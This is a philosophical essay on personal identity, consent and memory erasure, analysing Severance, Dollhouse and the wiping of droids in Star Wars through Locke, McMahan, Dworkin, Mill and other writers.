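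The separation between the two sets of memories may also be incomplete. In a counselling session at work, innie Mark models a tree out of clay. TV Obsessive connects it with the real tree where his outie sobs over Gemma.

### Locke's day man and night man

The series closely resembles Locke's case of the day man and the night man, who share a body but not a consciousness. Locke also imagined the reverse, in which one consciousness alternates between two bodies. He thought this would be a single person, just as a man is the same man in two suits of clothes.

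Locke believed the law already allowed for two persons in one body, since courts did not punish the sane man for what he did when mad. Courts did punish drunks for things they couldn't remember, but he put this down to a problem of proof, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence. Lumon could solve that problem, since it controls who is awake and when.

In the season 2 finale, innie Mark forces Drummond, a Lumon enforcer, into an elevator at gunpoint. TV Obsessive's *Severance S2E10 Recap* (2025) describes Mark switching to his outie mid-sentence. His hand clenches as he wakes, and the shot kills Drummond. Because innie Mark aimed the gun and outie Mark fired it, neither can answer for the whole act on Locke's account.

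The series differs from Locke's case in two ways that matter for the question of death. Locke's day man and night man seem to be equals, whereas outie Mark has decades of life behind him and innie Mark began as an adult, at work. Locke's men also alternate with day and night, while in *Severance* other people decide when an innie is awake. Lumon can wake an innie at home if it needs to question him, and an outie can keep his innie from ever waking again by resigning. The innie has no such power over the outie, short of killing them both.

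### Two people, one animal, or one man with two lives

In a 2025 teaching essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, Bertha Alvarez Manninen uses Severance to teach Locke's distinction between a man and a person. Innie Dylan and outie Dylan are the same man because they share an organism, but they are not the same person because they share no memories. She adds that innies and outies have different aims, and that by the end of the second season most of the characters think as Locke did. In *Severed Minds*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Jeremy Davis applies the two-person view to resignation. On that view, an outie who resigns when his innie hasn't asked him to is ending an innocent person's life without that person's consent. If the innie has begged to leave, as some do, resignation would still be a death, though perhaps a welcome one.

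Mark starts out with the opposite opinion. When someone in the first season refers to his work self as another person, he answers, "there is no 'other one.' It's me. I do the job." Manninen notes that he could defend this with animalism. Olson (2003) sets out the thinking-animal argument for that view in *An Argument for Animalism*. Applied to the severed floor, the argument implies that innie and outie are one individual, because the animal that thinks at Mark's desk also drives home at night. Peter West, a philosopher at Durham University, mentions a detail that supports this. In the first episode, Mark cuts his forehead in an accident at work and goes home with the cut, though he can't remember getting it.

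For an animalist, then, nobody dies when Burt, who runs another department, retires. But something bad may still have happened to him. Burt and Irving, one of Mark's colleagues, fell in love at work. Outside, Burt lives with his husband, Fields, and TV Obsessive's *Severance S2E6 Recap* (2025) notes that neither man's outie knows about the innies' relationship. If there is only one Burt, he has lost a man he loved and doesn't know it, which is very close to what happened to Joel.

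Still, innie Irving would not be comforted to hear that he will survive his dismissal because his body will go on living. David Shoemaker sets out the general objection that animalism fits badly with our practical concerns, and that this makes it less plausible as a theory of personal identity. An animalist can reply that a theory of what we are doesn't have to tell us what to care about. I think that reply works, but if we accept it, an innie may have reason to dread dismissal even though nobody dies.

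On a middle view, the innie and outie are one person with two lives. Herring, in *The secret at the heart of Severance*, writes of one body whose consciousness has split into "two separate streams". Licon comes close to this view. He describes the conflict between outie and innie as one "within a single person", and the innie as a future self who never remembers being the past one. He compares severed workers with real patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In some experiments, a patient's hand reached for an object while the patient, using the half of the brain that controls speech, denied seeing anything. Thomas Nagel, writing in 1971, doubted that these patients had any whole number of minds. On the middle view, Burt's retirement ends one of his two lives, with its own memories and attachments, and he carries on with the other.

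A critic could say that this is the two-person view under another name. Innie Mark reasons, knows himself as the same being from one shift to the next and has plans of his own, which is all Locke required of a person. A defender has to say that these abilities belong to the human being who has both lives, so when the two Marks argue, one man is disagreeing with himself. That reply sounds strained while the partition is in place, but much more plausible once someone removes it.

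### The last day at work

At the party Lumon gives Burt, his colleagues watch a video of his outie thanking them. Episodic Medium's *Rewind Review* observes that the outie is paying tribute to a man he does not know. Irving is furious with Milchick, the supervisor, who isn't severed and takes his memories home every night. Irving tells him that nobody can snuff those memories out "like you never existed", according to Severance Wiki's *Defiant Jazz*.

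In the second season, Irving nearly drowns Helena to make her admit that she has been posing as Helly. Milchick dismisses him on the spot, with "no formal valediction, catered or otherwise" (quoted in Den of Geek). The Ringer's *Severance Season 2 Episode 4 Recap* (2025) remarks that the innie will "effectively cease to exist", as Burt did. Irving's teammates then demand a funeral for him, according to BGR's *Severance Season 2, Episode 5 Recap*.

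An innie loses consciousness at the end of every workday, and the deprivation account of death explains why we don't treat this as dying. On that account, death harms people by depriving them of the future they would otherwise have had. The evening switch-off takes nothing from an innie's future, since his next shift follows at once as far as he can tell, but retirement takes all of it. The two may be identical while they are happening. Suppose an outie goes home on Friday meaning to return, then resigns by email on Sunday. His innie stepped into the elevator on Friday as he always did, and lost everything two days later without noticing. People who die in their sleep don't notice either, and most of us think they have lost a great deal.

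A better reason to hesitate over the word "death" is that Lumon can bring innies back. At the start of the second season, as The Escapist recounts, Milchick fires Irving and Dylan, then has to rehire them because Mark wants them back. They return with their memories intact, so their first dismissal turned out to be a temporary interruption. Death is normally permanent, but an innie may be able to return as long as his memories are still in the brain.

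A dismissed innie is therefore more like a patient in a coma whose doctors could wake him but never will. The patient is alive, but he loses what he would lose by dying. If someone drugged a healthy woman so that she slept until she died of old age, the fact that he hadn't killed her would be a poor defence. Manninen mentions a real parallel in the cases of Nancy Cruzan and Terri Schiavo, whose gravestones each carry two dates of death, one for the permanent loss of consciousness and one for the death of the body. Most of her students, when they discuss such cases, agree that a person dies when the mind does. Irving differs from Cruzan and Schiavo because somebody could still help him. This makes his dismissal less final than an execution, but Lumon also continues to withhold his life from him every day it leaves him switched off.

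If innie and outie are one individual, the deprivation account struggles to explain why Burt's retirement is bad for him. Retiring doesn't shorten his conscious life. The hours he used to spend at Lumon go to his outie, who can spend them at home with Fields. Anyone who only adds up the good experiences in Burt's future will conclude that he has lost nothing and may well have gained.

Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) offers a way around this. McMahan asks the reader to imagine being twenty and having a disease that will kill painlessly within five years. A treatment would allow some sixty more years of good life, but it would erase every memory and radically change the patient's character and values. Many people would be reluctant to take it, even if they accept that they would survive. McMahan explains that people's reason to care about their own future depends both on how good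 it would be and on how closely they are tied to the self who would live it. These ties include memory, character, lasting intentions and the continuity of the brain. He calls the resulting interest a "time-relative interest", because it belongs to someone at a particular time and can be weak even when the future is long and happy.

Suppose that Burt's innie would have worked for five more years, or about 10,000 hours. He has close ties to his future self in those years, who would remember him and still love Irving. He shares only a brain, some skills and perhaps a temperament with his outie. McMahan puts no numbers on such ties, but if the innie's interest in an hour of his outie's life is a tenth of his interest in an hour of his own, 10,000 hours of his outie's life are worth only 1,000 of his own to him. The fraction is invented, but any small one gives a similar result. McMahan's theory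 of identity bases a person's survival on the parts of the brain that produce consciousness, so he would probably count Burt as one individual throughout. Retirement would then be almost as bad for the innie as death, even though it would kill nobody.

How bad Burt's retirement is for his innie depends on the life that innie was leading. Davis doubts that an innie's life is worth living, since it contains no leisure, no projects outside work and no friendship that can outlast the job. Innie Mark disagrees. When his outie calls his two years at Lumon a nightmare, he replies that the innies "find ways to make it work". Burt had a good deal to lose because he had found Irving. By the time Lumon dismisses Irving, Burt has gone, and Irving walks off towards the woods looking contented. Lumon gave Burt a catered farewell and treated Irving more harshly, but Burt may have lost the happier life.

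Burt's outie might not accept that anything ended. According to Church Life Journal, he believes he has sinned badly and hopes that severance will let his innie be saved. Locke would have recognised this odd hope. West notes that who exactly would live the afterlife was a pressing question in Locke's day, and Locke's answer was whoever has the right consciousness. If Burt is correct, his innie has a separate soul, or will at least be judged separately, and retirement only sends him to the afterlife before his outie.

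Gemma's case is a much harder test of all this. Lumon has been holding her alive on a lower floor and has given her more than twenty innies. One knows only the dentist's chair, and another only a plane in turbulence. The newest exists in a single room, where she is taking a crib apart when outie Mark comes in and leads her out by the hand. As they escape, the doctor in charge shouts, "You'll kill them all!" The Ringer's *'Severance' Season 2 Finale Recap* (2025) concedes that he has a point.

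If every innie is a person, Mark's rescue of his wife, Gemma, ends over twenty lives. But Lumon was about to kill Gemma, and her innies would have died with her, so the rescue takes nothing from them that they would otherwise have had. An innie who spends every waking hour at the dentist also has no good future to lose. The one with the crib is minutes old and has hardly any memories or plans to tie her to her future. McMahan thinks death is less bad for newborn babies than for adults for much the same reason. But he thinks killing a person is a failure of respect, which is no less wrong when the victim had little to lose. So if innie Mark is a person, outie Mark can't justify ending him by pointing out that he is only two years old.

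### What merging would do to innie Mark

Reintegration removes the partition, and Mark's former colleague Petey is the first character in the series shown after undergoing it. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 3* (2022) describes his difficulty managing two sets of memories. His earliest memories of Lumon feel as old as those from when he was five, and he keeps slipping between the office and wherever he really is. He soon dies. Reghabi, the surgeon who treated him, insists that he died because he ignored her instructions, not because of the procedure.

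Petey remembers both lives as his own, and from his account, neither the innie nor the outie seems to have absorbed the other. This is awkward for the two-person view. If the merged Petey is the same person as the innie and the same person as the outie, then the innie and outie must have been the same person all along. Defenders of the two-person view have to say instead that at most one of them survived, or that both ended and a third person began. The middle view avoids this difficulty because, on that view, one man had two lives and now remembers both.

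Outie Mark begins reintegration in the second season to find Gemma. In the finale he tries to persuade his innie to accept it, and since they can never be awake together, they argue by leaving each other messages on a camcorder. The innie points out that his outie has been alive "20 times longer", so the merged man would be "way more you than me". The real ratio is, if anything, higher. Two years of eight-hour shifts, five days a week, come to about 4,000 waking hours. A man of forty who has been awake for sixteen hours a day has had more than 230,000, over fifty times as many.

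Innie Mark worries about how much of the merged man would come from him, but how much of him would be in the merged man seems to matter more for his survival. If reintegration works as Petey describes, all of his memories would be there. A woman of eighty had lived only a small part of her life by the age of five, but nobody thinks the child died because she went on to live many more years.

One person can hold two sets of memories more easily than two sets of desires. Innie Mark wants to stay with Helly, and outie Mark wants his wife back. The merged man would remember loving both women and would have to choose between them, with the outie's forty years of habit influencing his choice. Parfit discussed imaginary cases in which two people fuse, and thought that only the very self-satisfied would regard the resulting changes in their character and desires as death. That seems right about most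 people's quirks and opinions, but it is harsher on someone whose whole adult life has contained one great attachment, and who has good reason to think that the merged person would not choose it.

So merging would probably save innie Mark in the sense that matters most, though much less fully than it would save his outie. It would be far better for him than never waking again, but worse than more days with Helly. Harmony Cobel, who used to run the severed floor, tells him he won't get more days because Lumon will have no use for him once he finishes his current project. If he believed her, he ought to merge. But she has lied to him before, his outie gets Helly's name wrong, and the only merged man in the story whose fate is known is dead. He also has the other innies to think about, since bringing down Lumon could end them all and Helena is unlikely to agree to merge with Helly. His refusal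 is a sensible judgement about whom to trust, whichever theory of identity is right.

Innie Mark gets Gemma to the exit, but he stays on his own side of the door and runs back down the corridor with Helly. Philosophers have had little time to consider this ending. *Reintegrating Severance*, an essay collection edited by Dawes and Isacoff (2024), came out before the second season, although it already had a chapter on how severed minds might communicate with themselves. A third season was shooting in August 2026, according to SuperHeroHype's *Adam Scott Has Amazing News for Severance Fans After That Long Wait* (2026), so the writers can still decide how long innie Mark survives.

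## Signing up to be wiped: contracts in Severance and Dollhouse

The usual defence of severance is that every severed worker volunteered for it. This defence relies on the principle that nobody should interfere with choices that affect only the person making them, which Kreuder explains for the Prindle Institute (2022) before criticising the procedure. If an innie is a separate person, or even just a separate life with its own attachments, an outie who signs the contract is also deciding for somebody who has no say.

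*Dollhouse* raises the same problem with a different kind of contract. The Dollhouse is a secret business, owned by the Rossum Corporation, that hires out people called Actives to rich clients. Recruits give up five years and, according to the Dollhouse Wiki, leave with a large sum of money and no memory of anything they did. Meanwhile, the recruit's own mind is kept in storage. Between jobs, the Active is in a childlike blank state, spending the time on yoga, massages and swimming and doing whatever the staff ask. For each job, the programmer, Topher Brink, loads an invented personality, which he calls an "imprint". Most imprints last for only one job, whereas an innie at least returns to the office the next day.

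### What the recruits know

Adelle DeWitt, who runs the Los Angeles Dollhouse, looks for people in trouble. In one episode, described in the Dollhouse Wiki's *Echoes*, she tells a student called Samuel that she knows the bank is about to repossess his mother's house. If he serves five years, his mother will get a monthly stipend that covers all her needs. In another episode's mock street interviews about the Dollhouse, one woman likes the idea of paying no rent and going to parties with rich people, but another says that anyone who volunteers to be a slave must be one already. The Dollhouse Wiki supports the second woman's view, since the first seems to be volunteering because she is poor.

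The three main female Actives become Actives in very different ways. Echo was Caroline Farrell, an activist. A Rossum guard shot and killed her boyfriend during a break-in at one of the company's laboratories, and she then attacked Rossum until it caught her. When DeWitt offered her the contract, Caroline asked "what choice do I have?" before signing. Pressure alone doesn't always invalidate an agreement, as courts accept guilty pleas from defendants trying to avoid a longer sentence. But a judge is supposed to have no stake in the plea, whereas Rossum was Caroline's enemy and stood to profit from her signature.

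November was Madeline Costley, who joined because her baby daughter had died of cancer and she couldn't bear the grief. Nobody forced her, and of the three she is the most like Joel. She gets out two years early on full pay, and when someone asks whether she is happy, she says she is not sad. But she didn't know what she had agreed to. The Dollhouse had planted her as an FBI agent's girlfriend to spy on him, and DeWitt had turned her into a killer with a phone call. When a senator shows Madeline photographs of the killing, she agrees to testify against the Dollhouse.

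Sierra didn't agree. She was Priya Tsetsang, a painter who rejected a wealthy psychiatrist named Nolan Kinnard. He drugged her until she seemed to have schizophrenia, handed her over to the Dollhouse and then hired her repeatedly for sex. Priya told Topher that somebody had kidnapped her and was poisoning her, and he thought this was a symptom. When Topher learns the truth and restores her, she confronts Kinnard, who attacks her with a knife, and she stabs him to death. She then chooses to go back to the Dollhouse, partly because she loves another Active there, and asks Topher never to return her memory of that day. She now knows more about the business than Caroline or Madeline did when they signed, but she has just killed a man, and her only alternative is to live with the memory.

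Lumon's recruits aren't well informed either. Mark took his job to escape his grief for Gemma, whom Lumon was secretly holding alive. A court would normally let someone cancel a contract if the other side had deceived him about his main reason for signing, so Mark's agreement fails whether or not his innie is a separate person. Helena is an Eagan and had herself severed to promote the procedure. She is probably the best-informed signer in either series, yet she treats her innie, Helly, worse than any other outie treats theirs, so the better disclosure that would have helped Mark would not have helped Helly.

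### Who does the suffering

In the first season, Mark's sister Devon meets a senator's wife, Gabby Arteta, at a birthing retreat. When they meet again, Gabby doesn't recognise her. Devon suspects that Gabby had herself severed so that an innie would go through labour for her. SlashFilm's *The Philosophy Of Severance* compares this with Helena, who treats Helly's misery as something happening to another woman. An anaesthetic would have reduced the pain, but severance gives all of it to someone who wakes up in labour and may never see the child again.

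Lumon takes this much further with Gemma, whose many innies each endure a different room. Medical Health Humanities' *severing the academic mind* (2025) describes one who writes thank-you notes in an eternal Christmas. Unlike an office innie, who has colleagues and can fall in love, she has only this task. The series hasn't shown Gemma agreeing to any of it.

Licon describes the arrangement as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, makes decisions on behalf of another, the principal, but has different incentives. For example, a lawyer might give a client bad advice because he wants her convicted. In *Severance*, the outie is the agent. He decides whether his innie will work and on what terms, then collects the pay while the innie endures the confinement and boredom.

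An innie has none of the usual remedies for this problem. A client who discovers that her lawyer is working against her can sack him or complain to his professional body, but Helly has no such options against Helena. Licon adds that the partition protects outies from guilt. People often avoid finding out how their choices harm others, and a severed worker doesn't have to try. An outie can sincerely believe he is a decent man because all the evidence against it is in memories he can't reach.

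### Asking to leave

Helly tries to resign on her first day. She walks out through the stairwell door and immediately finds herself walking back in, because Helena wakes up on the other side and turns round. She tries to smuggle out a note, but the elevator detects it. Eventually she threatens to mutilate herself with a paper cutter, and Cobel lets her record a resignation request. Helena replies by video that she is a person and Helly is not, and that she will make Helly's life miserable if Helly ever hurts herself. Helly then hangs herself in the elevator, timing it so that Helena will wake up in the noose. She survives, and Helena sends her back to work.

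Dylan, one of Helly's colleagues, gets a kinder response in the second season. His innie has fallen in love with his outie's wife, Gretchen, who has been visiting him at Lumon, and he fills in a resignation form when she ends the visits. The outie had angrily threatened to quit over a kiss between Gretchen and the innie, but he answers the form with a generous letter saying that he would like the innie to stay. He could have written a cruel one, or quit in anger without asking anybody, whereas the innie had to apply to resign.

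Gemma's escape attempt shows how well a memory partition can prevent someone from withdrawing consent. She knocks down the doctor who is holding her and reaches the elevator. When the doors open on the severed floor, she has become Ms. Casey, an innie who doesn't know why she is there, and Milchick tells her to go back down.

In *Dollhouse*, DeWitt once lets four Actives wake with most of their original personalities and try to escape. Echo gets the others out, then goes back and forces DeWitt at gunpoint to release everybody else. All four then fall asleep as planned, because DeWitt and the house doctor had arranged the escape to settle whatever was troubling them. DeWitt has now seen that the woman who signed the contract wants it to end, and she puts her back to work anyway. In *Eternal Sunshine*, the technicians wiping Joel's memory at least could not see that he wanted them to stop.

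### Making a person to do the job

In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Jeremy Davis argues that the signer's consent does not make severance permissible, because the procedure creates a new person and so is more like having a child than accepting a job. Davis says it is wrong to create people whose lives will be "devoid of autonomy and not worth ...". He thinks innies have such lives, since only their outies can release them and all the benefits of their work go to someone else. He calls the innie a kind of slave and concludes that severance would be wrong at any company.

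Davis could drop the claim that an innie's life isn't worth living, which innie Mark would dispute. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1982) imagined a couple who want money for a yacht and accept a slaveholder's payment to conceive a child who will be his slave. The child may be glad to be alive, and would never have existed without the payment. Most people still think the couple acted very badly. If they are right, outies can't excuse themselves by saying that their innies enjoy the office.

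A defender of Lumon might reply that nobody consents to being born. But parents are supposed to decide for the child's sake, and to hand over control as the child becomes able to use it. An innie can reason like an adult from the first morning and never gets any control. Davis wrote after the first season, and in the second the innies win some concessions, such as Dylan's visits from Gretchen, by being difficult to replace, as other workers have. Lumon can still withdraw these concessions whenever it likes.

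Davis's argument depends on the innie being a new person. Anyone who thinks the innie and outie are one person with two lives needs a different reason to doubt the contract. Real agreements people make about their future selves are the best place to look for one.

### Promises made for a later self

In an advance directive, a person states how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and seemed very happy. He asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought they should follow it, because a person has an interest in how her life goes as a whole, as well as in having pleasant experiences, and only the earlier Margo could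 judge what would suit her whole life.

The law professor Rebecca Dresser (1995) replied that doctors should put the living patient first, and that it would be wrong to let Margo, who enjoys her days, die for the sake of values she no longer remembers. Dresser pointed out that people often sign these documents with little idea of what dementia will be like for them. A Dutch doctor faced this conflict in 2016, when a woman with dementia had left a written request for euthanasia but gave mixed signals about wanting to die. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held the woman down when she moved during the procedure. The Dutch courts cleared the doctor of any crime.

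Dworkin's argument doesn't help Helena, though it may seem to. He held that an earlier decision stands because nobody capable of autonomy has since overturned it. Margo can't overturn hers, but Helly understands her situation and makes a new decision within minutes of waking up. A blank Active is much more like Margo. Even so, advance directives exist to protect the patient's idea of a good life, and no hospital would honour one that let a nursing home hire the patient out to strangers.

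Self-binding agreements in psychiatry look even closer to these contracts, because they are meant to override a later refusal. Someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, authorise doctors to admit her to hospital during a future episode of mania even if she objects. Lawyers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK and found that 82 per cent supported the idea. Most supporters said this was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

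The patient's illness justifies ignoring her refusal, but Helly isn't ill. The patient also recovers, remembers at least some of what happened, and can cancel the agreement if she thinks it was a mistake. But Caroline will wake up after five years with a good deal of money and no memory of the work. Any gratitude she feels won't mean much, because she won't know what she is grateful for.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a more extreme promise, selling oneself into slavery. He thought society should generally let adults make their own mistakes, but he would not allow this one. The reason for respecting a person's choices is to protect his freedom, and this choice would end it. Mill wrote that liberty can't require that someone be "free not to be free". TV Obsessive asks how a free choice could violate the chooser's own autonomy, and Mill's answer is by removing all later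 choices. A Prindle Institute essay on drug use extends the argument to anyone who deliberately becomes unable to govern himself. That goes too far, since it would seem to rule out a general anaesthetic.

Mill's argument against voluntary slavery doesn't straightforwardly condemn the Dollhouse, because its contracts last only five years. But he also doubted that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to back out of, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. His argument fits *Severance* better, because the innie will never do anything but work, even though the outie can quit whenever he wants. But if the innie is a different person, the outie has sold someone else rather than himself, which Mill could condemn more simply.

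### Who had the right to sign?

These comparisons all lead to the same dilemma. If Helly is the woman who signed the contract, she should be able to cancel it, like any other worker. If she is somebody else, Helena had no right to sign for her. Helena tries to avoid both conclusions by treating Helly as separate enough that Helly's suffering doesn't count as her own, but also as so much a part of her that one signature covers them both.

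Someone could accept that Helly and Helena are one woman and still deny that she may cancel the contract. Soldiers can't usually resign in the middle of their service, and a borrower can't cancel a mortgage because he has forgotten why he wanted the house. Helly doesn't know why Helena signed, and perhaps a person should know her own reasons before she overrides them. This is a fair reason to make her wait a week and tell her the facts, but not to refuse her permanently, especially as Helena knows just as little about life on the severed floor. Even with a valid contract, an employer can normally only claim compensation, not get a court order forcing someone to keep working.

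A reader could also accept that there are two women and still give Helena some authority, since parents and guardians sign for other people all the time. But a guardian has to act in the interests of the person she represents, which Helena would fail to do from the first day, and a court can remove a guardian who keeps that person's money for herself.

If innie and outie are one person with two lives, the signer does have some authority over both lives. But the two lives still have conflicting interests, and it isn't clear why the older one's should always come first. Conjoined twins, by comparison, share organs and have to agree about a great deal, but nobody thinks that one twin could sign an employment contract committing the other to do all the work. The fairest rule for a shared body seems to be that neither self can commit the other to anything serious without asking.

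This gives Helly a veto, but it may not be much use to her. An ordinary employee who hates her job can quit, whereas an innie has to choose between the job and something very like death. So the fact that most innies keep coming to work is poor evidence that they agree to it.

### Sex and danger

An imprint will often say yes to a client and mean it. Every year, internet billionaire Joel Mynor hires Echo to play his wife, who died in a traffic accident on the day he was going to surprise her with their new house. The imprint believes she is married to him and is delighted by the house. But the company he is paying has built both her affection and the false beliefs it rests on. Upbringing and hormones also shape what people want without their consent, but not usually to a paying customer's order. A person can also come to question those influences over the years, while Echo's imprint has only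 an afternoon to do so.

Caroline's signature can't supply the missing consent. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that people can't consent in advance to sex that takes place while they are unconscious, because they must be able to change their minds at any point. Caroline isn't unconscious in the ordinary sense during a job, but her mind is on a storage device, so she can't withdraw her consent either.

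The blank state is a simpler case. Sierra's handler, the man assigned to protect her, rapes her several times while she is blank, and she tells him she doesn't want to "play the game". She may not understand enough to agree to sex, but refusing it takes much less understanding. Similarly, British law sometimes allows medical researchers to include people who lack the capacity to consent, but the researchers generally have to stop if the person seems to object.

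Innies are adults with all their faculties, so when innie Mark and Helly sleep together, each can give real consent to the other. Neither has asked permission from the outie who shares their body, but married outies don't ask their innies either. One self's actions concern the other mainly when they have lasting effects, such as a pregnancy or an infection.

Earlier in the second season, innie Mark sleeps with Helena while she is pretending to be Helly. Dan Erickson, the series creator, has said that in a way both Mark and Helly were used. English law presumes that there is no consent when someone obtains sex by impersonating a person the victim knows, so whether the presumption would apply here may depend on whether Helly and Helena are two people. If they are the same woman, Helena has impersonated nobody. But she has still tricked Mark, who would not have wanted her if he had known, which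 suggests that she wronged him whether or not she and Helly are two people.

Whether Echo has accepted the danger depends more on the job. In the first episode of *Dollhouse*, she becomes a hostage negotiator who knows that the kidnappers may kill her. If Caroline had agreed to that kind of work, and the negotiator were free to turn it down, the risk would be hard to distinguish from the one a real negotiator takes. In the next episode, Echo thinks she is on a romantic weekend in the wilderness until her date starts hunting her with a bow. She hasn't accepted that risk in any sense. Topher has also made her trust her handler completely, so she can't be said to have weighed the handler's advice.

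### What a fair contract would need

Licon doesn't want to ban severance outright, and offers two cases that he thinks could be permissible. One is an intelligence officer who has herself severed so that nobody can force secrets out of her, which both of her selves might endorse on reflection. The example is plausible, provided that she has thought about what interrogators might do to a self who has nothing to tell them. The other is Burt, whose outie regards severance as a spiritual discipline. His motives may be better than Helena's, but nobody consulted his innie either, and the second season reveals that the outie used to drive people to unknown fates for Lumon. Licon's test is whether the outie treats the innie as someone with a stake in the decision or as a tool. Burt's outie cared what became of his innie, but seems to have decided alone what would be good for that self.

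To pass that test, a company would have to ask the innie. It can't ask her beforehand, but it could in the first hour, after telling her truthfully who her outie is, why she signed and what the work involves. If she refused, the company would have to remove the partition or never wake her again, and she would lose less from either than she would after two years of friendships. She would also need an adviser the company doesn't employ and a way to speak to her outie, such as the camcorder the two Marks use.

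The innie would need a way to stop working without ceasing to exist, such as evenings or weekends of her own. This would make severance much less attractive to outies, who would have to give up part of their lives in return for the hours they avoid. A woman who wanted an innie to give birth for her might have to let that innie help raise the child. Some people, perhaps including the intelligence officer, would still sign on these terms.

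The Dollhouse could easily treat the people who sign its contracts fairly. It has their minds in storage, so it could wake Caroline every few months, show her a record of what her body had been doing and ask whether she wanted to continue. Treating its imprints fairly is much harder. The house doctor, Claire Saunders, discovers that she is an imprint herself, in the body of an Active called Whiskey. By then she has a profession and memories she is attached to, and she refuses to let Topher restore the original woman because she thinks she would die. If the original woman signed the usual contract, the Dollhouse owes her the body back after five years. But Saunders never agreed to give it up, and no contract clause could satisfy them both.

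## Wiping as maintenance of property: Star Wars and Detroit: Become Human

In *Star Wars*, people buy and sell droids, as the saga calls its robots, and an owner can erase a droid's memory without its consent. If droids are only equipment, this needs no more defence than clearing a phone before selling it. But the films also make two of them, the fretful translator C-3PO and the stubborn mechanic R2-D2, into characters audiences have loved since 1977.

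### Two orders given in passing

In the first film, the farmer Owen Lars buys both droids from Jawas, the desert scavengers who captured them. Over dinner, his nephew Luke mentions that R2-D2 says he belongs to someone named Obi-Wan Kenobi. In the published screenplay, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, Owen tells Luke to take the droid into town the next day and "have its memory flushed". He adds, "It belongs to us now." Luke asks only what happens if the previous owner comes looking, and they soon move on to the harvest.

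Owen wants the wipe because the name Kenobi alarms him and he is afraid that Luke has too much of his father in him, not really for maintenance. The wipe never happens, because R2-D2 runs away that night. To escape, he first gets Luke to remove his restraining bolt, which the official website's *Restraining Bolt* describes as a small device that limits a droid to the behaviour its owner wants. He claims that the bolt is interfering with a recording Luke is desperate to see. Once the bolt is off, the recording stops and R2-D2 pretends not to know what recording Luke means.

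C-3PO stays behind and hides, and when Luke finds him he begs, "Please don't deactivate me." In a later exchange, Luke says that his uncle would probably only switch C-3PO off for a day or so, but even that horrifies the droid. The University of Illinois Library's *Longer Search for R2-D2* explains that this exchange was cut for technical reasons.

*Revenge of the Sith* (2005) takes place about nineteen years earlier. Senator Bail Organa, who is about to adopt the newborn Leia, hands the two droids to a ship's captain. His instructions, as quoted on IMDb, are "Treat them well, clean them up, have the protocol droid's mind wiped." C-3PO, the protocol droid, says "What?" and "Oh, no!" while R2-D2 chuckles. Alpaugh, in *It's Our Lot in Life*, explains that Organa is protecting secrets, such as that Luke and Leia are related and who their father is. R2-D2 keeps his memory because he is less likely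 to reveal anything. According to Screen Rant's *Star Wars*, the film-makers also needed C-3PO to know none of this at the start of the 1977 film.

Organa has a much better excuse than Owen. The Emperor would hunt Leia if he knew about her, and C-3PO can't stop talking. If a human servant had been equally indiscreet, some people would accept wiping his memory as a last resort, but they would expect Organa to try something else first, such as keeping him on the ship, and to explain himself. Organa mentions the wipe alongside the droids' cleaning. A comic that retells the scene, summarised in Archivum's *Memory Loss*, makes it sadder. C-3PO tries to raise his doubts with the captain, who has to leave for the bridge and tells R2-D2 to carry out the "full flush". The wipe will erase everything C-3PO knew about Padmé, the droids' previous owner, who has just died, along with his grief for her.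 While he waits, he wonders whether he and R2-D2 could have done more to save her.

### Why owners wipe their droids

The idea that wiping stops droids from becoming independent comes mostly from reference works and commentary, and neither Owen nor Organa mentions it. According to the official website's entry on an Imperial droid, *C2-B5*, the Empire, unlike the Rebel Alliance, wipes its droids often "to keep them subservient". Archivum's *Memory wipe* gives the example of STALKER-1, a mining droid that turned into a hunter after years without a reset. Surf Wiki attributes to the saga's background material the stronger claim that most droids begin without true sentience but may develop it as they gain experience, unless they are wiped regularly.

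Asher-Perrin (2013), in *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By*, applies this to R2-D2 and C-3PO, whose strong personalities would then come from having avoided wipes. This fits R2-D2, who has never had a full wipe according to Wookieepedia's *R2-D2*, better than it fits C-3PO. C-3PO loses his whole past on Organa's order, yet nineteen years later he is as anxious and fussy as ever. He may have had time to develop a second personality just like the first, but it seems more likely that he still has the temperament his maker gave him.

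Security is another reason to wipe droids. During the Clone Wars, the Republic's standard practice is to wipe droids like R2-D2 after every mission so that a captured one can't give anything away. Anakin Skywalker, Luke's father, doesn't wipe R2-D2. According to the official *Downfall of a Droid Episode Gallery*, the droid is carrying the Republic's military secrets when he goes missing in battle. Baver, in *The Clone Wars Rewatch*, finds Anakin's attachment sweet but admits that it endangers the entire fleet. She is right about the danger, but security doesn't require a full wipe. Archivum describes a bounty hunter who kidnaps both droids, searches their memories and then erases only the kidnapping. If a criminal can be that precise, the Republic could delete only its battle plans, and Organa could be just as selective.

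The other rationale, that wiping prevents independence, is a problem because wiping also destroys any evidence that a droid has a personality. Wookieepedia's *Droid rights* reports that campaigners within the story ask why anyone recommends wipes if droids have no personalities. Suppose an owner notices that her cleaning droid has started to tell jokes and argue about the order of the rooms. These could be faults, or signs that the droid has become someone. If she follows the usual advice and has it wiped, she will never find out. The droid's docility the next day will strengthen her belief that droids are docile, even though the wipe caused it.

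In one Star Wars story, a starfighter's computer becomes difficult, and BB-8, himself a droid, thinks it needs a wipe. Such quirks don't prove that the computer has a mind. Giant Freakin Robot's *Are Star Wars Droids Sentient AI Or Not?* defends wiping by arguing that the droids in the background of most scenes are mindless, and that regular wipes should keep them so. If that is true, wiping them is more like contraception than killing, because it stops a mind from forming and there is nobody yet to wrong. But this defence works only if the owner wipes the droid before a mind forms. Quirks suggest that one may already have formed, so an owner who waits for them may be too late. Setting a safe schedule would require careful study of droids that had never been wiped. The best known of these, R2-D2, is brave, inventive and loyal to his friends.

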